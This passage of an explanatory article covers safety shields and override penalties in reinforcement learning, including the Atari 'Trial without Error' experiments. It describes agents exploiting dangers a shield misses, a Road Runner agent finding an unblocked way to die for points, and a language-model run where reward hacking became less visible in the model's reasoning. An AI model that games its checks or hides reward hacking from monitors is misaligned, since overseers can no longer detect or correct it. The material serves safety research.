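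The penalty can also keep affecting the learner after the shield is corrected. If the designer fixes the shield and training continues, the learner still values opening at 7 and must try it to learn that the true value is 10. With the exponential choice rule from earlier and τ = 0.2, it tries opening about once in 150 visits. If β had been 2, it would try only about once in 22,000 visits. A designer who expects to loosen the shield therefore has a reason to keep β small. Another option is to raise the stored value of each newly allowed action to that of its old replacement.

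Some blocked actions are almost harmless. In one of Carr and colleagues' tasks, an agent must reach a door without being caught by a faster robot, and the shield blocks moves that have only a very small chance of causing a collision. Unshielded agents rarely collided when they made these moves, and they earned about as much reward as shielded agents.

### Shields that learn from data

A designer without a reliable model can estimate one during training. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Its method counts transitions as the learner explores and can calculate a range for each action's risk. If the range is 10 to 30 percent and the limit is 20 percent, a robust shield uses the upper end and blocks the action, while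 an optimistic shield uses the lower end and allows it.

A robust shield can wrongly block an action indefinitely. One of the estimators uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error. For a single probability, it gives a 95 percent interval of about 10 percentage points either way after 185 tries. An action with an observed risk of 10 percent would therefore need about 185 tries before a robust shield with a 20 percent limit accepted it, but the learner can't try the action while the shield blocks it. Brorholt and colleagues warn that an overly cautious shield can, in the extreme, prevent the exploration needed to improve it.

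*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that statistical errors in single best estimates of the dynamics undermine a shield's guarantee. Its own shield is more cautious early in training so that it can keep the learner safe with high confidence throughout, and it becomes less restrictive as the model improves.

The shield in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) instead leans toward allowing actions whose safety is uncertain. It starts with no model and learns one by grouping situations that seem alike. The standard grouping algorithm treats two situations as alike unless the data contradict this, so early in training it often classifies safe actions as unsafe. The paper's version groups situations only when a long example supports doing so, and it allows actions that the learner has never tried.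 In the paper's experiments, this shield substantially reduced undesired events during training and often improved the final controller.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) proposes another remedy, which is to relax the shield's threshold only when the agent stops making progress and restore it once progress resumes. If overrides are penalized, each change of threshold would also make older penalized records misleading. Dyna-SAuR avoids this problem by deleting those records.

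### Dangers that the shield misses

A penalty for blocked actions teaches the learner to avoid being blocked, which is the same as acting safely only if the shield catches every danger. Suppose a robot can take any of 100 dangerous shortcuts. The task reward ignores the danger, so each shortcut earns 10, while the safe route earns 8. The shield blocks 99 of the shortcuts and substitutes the safe route for each.

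With β = 1, each of the 99 detected shortcuts is worth 7, the safe route is worth 8, and the undetected shortcut is worth 10. A learner that finds the undetected shortcut will take it every time, even though the shield catches 99 percent of the dangerous actions. Raising β to 100 lowers the value of each detected shortcut to −92 but leaves the undetected one at 10.

A larger penalty does help if the shield misses dangers at random. If it catches a given shortcut with probability c on each attempt, that shortcut is worth

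c · (8 − β) + (1 − c) · 10

This is less than 8 when the penalty β is above 2(1 − c)/c, where c is the fraction of the time the shield catches the shortcut. The penalty must exceed about 0.22 if the shield catches the shortcut 90 percent of the time, 2 at 50 percent and 18 at 10 percent. If the shield never catches it, no penalty is large enough.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes a parallel from the safety card for Google's language model Gemini 4 Argon. In a small run that trained on the model's written reasoning, terms related to reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent, while the share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

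### A learned blocker in three Atari games

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested a shield that learned from human decisions. For the first four and a half hours of training, a person watched the agent play and blocked any action that would cause a "catastrophe", which the researchers defined separately for each game. They then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and take over. For each blocked action, the agent received a penalty in place of the usual reward.

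| Game | Catastrophe | Replacement for a blocked action | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | "Up" | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the agent's own defensive barriers | The same action without firing | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on Level 1 | The agent chooses again | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

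The researchers accepted false alarms to avoid missing catastrophes. They could start with a Blocker that stopped almost anything suspicious, then loosen it until the agent was able to learn the game.

Other agents, trained for comparison, still received penalties after the human phase, but nothing blocked their actions. The penalty exceeded the best total score by 46 points in Pong and 15,000 in Road Runner, so an agent could never gain by causing a catastrophe. In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm limited every reward to 1 or −1, which ruled out such a large penalty. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but their catastrophe rate did not appear to approach zero in any of the games.

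The shielded Pong agent also kept proposing catastrophic actions, in about 1.2 of every 100 episodes. Random choice was only part of the reason. When the agent always chose its top-rated action but kept learning, the rate was 7.9 per 100. When it stopped learning but still made random choices, the rate was 0.3, and with neither learning nor random choices it was zero.

Saunders and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. An agent that has learned to avoid blocked actions receives few new penalties, so it gets little further training on avoiding them. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. A policy that passes a test with the shield off may therefore fail a later one if training continues.

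In the game Road Runner, an agent learned a way to die that its learned shield, the Blocker, failed to prevent. Dying at the right moment can raise the agent's score, because it then repeats part of Level 1, where it earns more points than on Level 2. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual form of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It moved along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for its pursuer, the Coyote. The death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The Blocker presumably failed because this position looked unlike its training examples.

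The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labeling mistakes in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. A larger penalty could not have prevented these deaths, because the Blocker was not detecting them.

In Pong, the Blocker stopped every catastrophe even when paired with other agents, including one that had been rewarded for causing catastrophes. Such an agent is a useful test of a learned shield because its rewards push it toward dangerous states that ordinary training might not reach.

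### How the penalty can starve a learned shield of data

In Space Invaders, the agent starts at the left of the screen. After the overseer blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it received no penalty. For many episodes it never went under the middle or right barrier, so the Blocker had no examples of shots at them. The researchers estimated that collecting enough examples would take 70 hours of human work. They solved the problem by starting some episodes at the center or right.

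They also give a formula for the human time needed:

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of attempted catastrophes took about four and a half hours (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per example × 120 examples). Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, only about one observation in 100,000 showed an attempt, so collecting 120 examples would take about 110 days. A designer who trains a shield this way should collect the examples before the penalty has taken full effect, or use a separate agent that seeks out danger.

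*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) avoids human labeling by letting the agent make each mistake once. The shield stores each catastrophic state-action pair in a table and blocks it from then on. If the agent identifies its mistakes correctly, the table never causes a false alarm, but it can't prevent a mistake that no agent has made before. A learned classifier could recognize new dangers, but it might also raise false alarms and allow repeated mistakes. Shperberg and colleagues suggest combining the table with a classifier.

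The researchers tested the table in a grid where the agent earned 10 for reaching its goal and lost 1,000 for stepping in lava, whose position varied. When a single agent trained toward one goal, only PPO with the table found the best policy. Ordinary PPO mostly learned not to move. They suggest that it kept repeating mistakes and receiving the large negative reward, whereas the table allowed each mistake only once. When ten agents shared a table, they reached the best policy about ten times faster than agents with separate tables.

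The table also requires someone to identify which action caused a catastrophe. In the water tank, that action is opening the valve, several seconds before the spill. The experiment assumes the agent receives this information immediately.

*UniIntervene++* (2026) trains an intervention agent alongside the policy instead of only imitating a fixed set of human decisions. The agent learns when to take over, what to do and when to return control, and a person can still step in if needed.

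### A rule the learner cannot see

A learner can draw the wrong lesson from even a perfect shield if it can't tell when the shield will intervene. The tank's three-second valve rule is one example. Another is Alshiekh and colleagues' rule that the robot must not stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. Suppose the robot arrives at a bomb, and the shield accepts two proposals to stay, then replaces the third with a move away. The shield counts the steps, but the learner observes only the robot's position.

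If the robot always proposes to stay, the shield blocks a third of its proposals, and the average penalty is β/3. Suppose each accepted stay earns 1 more than leaving. The average advantage of staying is then 2/3 − β/3, so the learner prefers to stay if β is below 2 and to leave if it is above 2.

| Policy | Gain per visit, β = 1 | Gain per visit, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Always propose staying | 1 | −1 |
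| Never propose staying | 0 | 0 |
| Stay twice, then leave | 2 | 2 |

The last policy is the best at any positive β, but a learner without a count or a memory can't follow it. Such a learner can do a little better by choosing at random. With β = 3, for example, it gains 0.38 per visit by proposing to stay about 46 percent of the time.

With β = 3, the learner may also alternate between the two extremes. Once it has stopped staying, its few exploratory stays are nearly always the first of a visit, which the shield accepts. Staying then looks worthwhile again, so the learner resumes it and is penalized.

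The remedy is to show the learner the shield's internal state, here the count, as Alshiekh and colleagues assume in their convergence argument. This makes the learning problem larger, but in this example only the bomb squares need a count, and a rule such as "never hit a wall" requires no memory of earlier steps. More complicated rules can need much more. For the water tank, Alshiekh and colleagues built the shield by solving a game with 602 states.

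### Tests under partial observability

Sometimes neither the learner nor the shield can observe the full state of the environment. Carr and colleagues address this with a *state estimator*, which uses past observations and actions to list every state the environment could be in. The shield allows an action only if the agent can still stay safe and reach its goal afterwards, whatever it observes next. The learner receives the estimator's list as an extra input and chooses from the allowed actions, and there is no override penalty.

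In tests on six grid tasks with five learning algorithms, both the shield and the state estimator generally sped up learning, but the shield helped more. In a maze with hidden traps, a shielded learner learned quickly with the estimator, but without it needed roughly 2,000 episodes to learn how its observations related to its position and to the rewards.

They also tested removing the shield, either suddenly after 1,000 episodes or gradually, by applying it with a probability that fell from 1 to 0. The table gives violations over 5,000 episodes, averaged across the six tasks, for REINFORCE, a simple on-policy algorithm.

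| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Removing the shield gradually led to about a hundredth as many violations after learning as removing it suddenly. Unlike with an override penalty, the learner sometimes experiences the real result of an action the shield would have blocked. The method is therefore suitable only where a few real violations are acceptable, such as in a simulator.

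Gradual removal could also correct false alarms. In the tank at 95 liters, suppose the shield is on with probability p. Proposing to open is then worth

p · (8 − β) + (1 − p) · 10

This exceeds 8 once p falls below 2/(2 + β). With β = 1, opening becomes the better choice when the shield is on less than two thirds of the time. With β = 10, the shield must be on less than one sixth of the time, so a large penalty delays the correction.

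The state estimator has to keep running after the designer removes the shield, because the policy depends on its output. For the bomb rule, the estimator is a simple counter, but Carr and colleagues' estimator also needs a model of which transitions are possible.

The agent's perception may be wrong as well as incomplete. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) therefore bases the shield's decision on a set of states the agent might be in, instead of a single best guess. The number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of states the perception system can report (ten states give 1,023 nonempty sets), so the paper suggests computing the shield during operation, only for the sets that occur.
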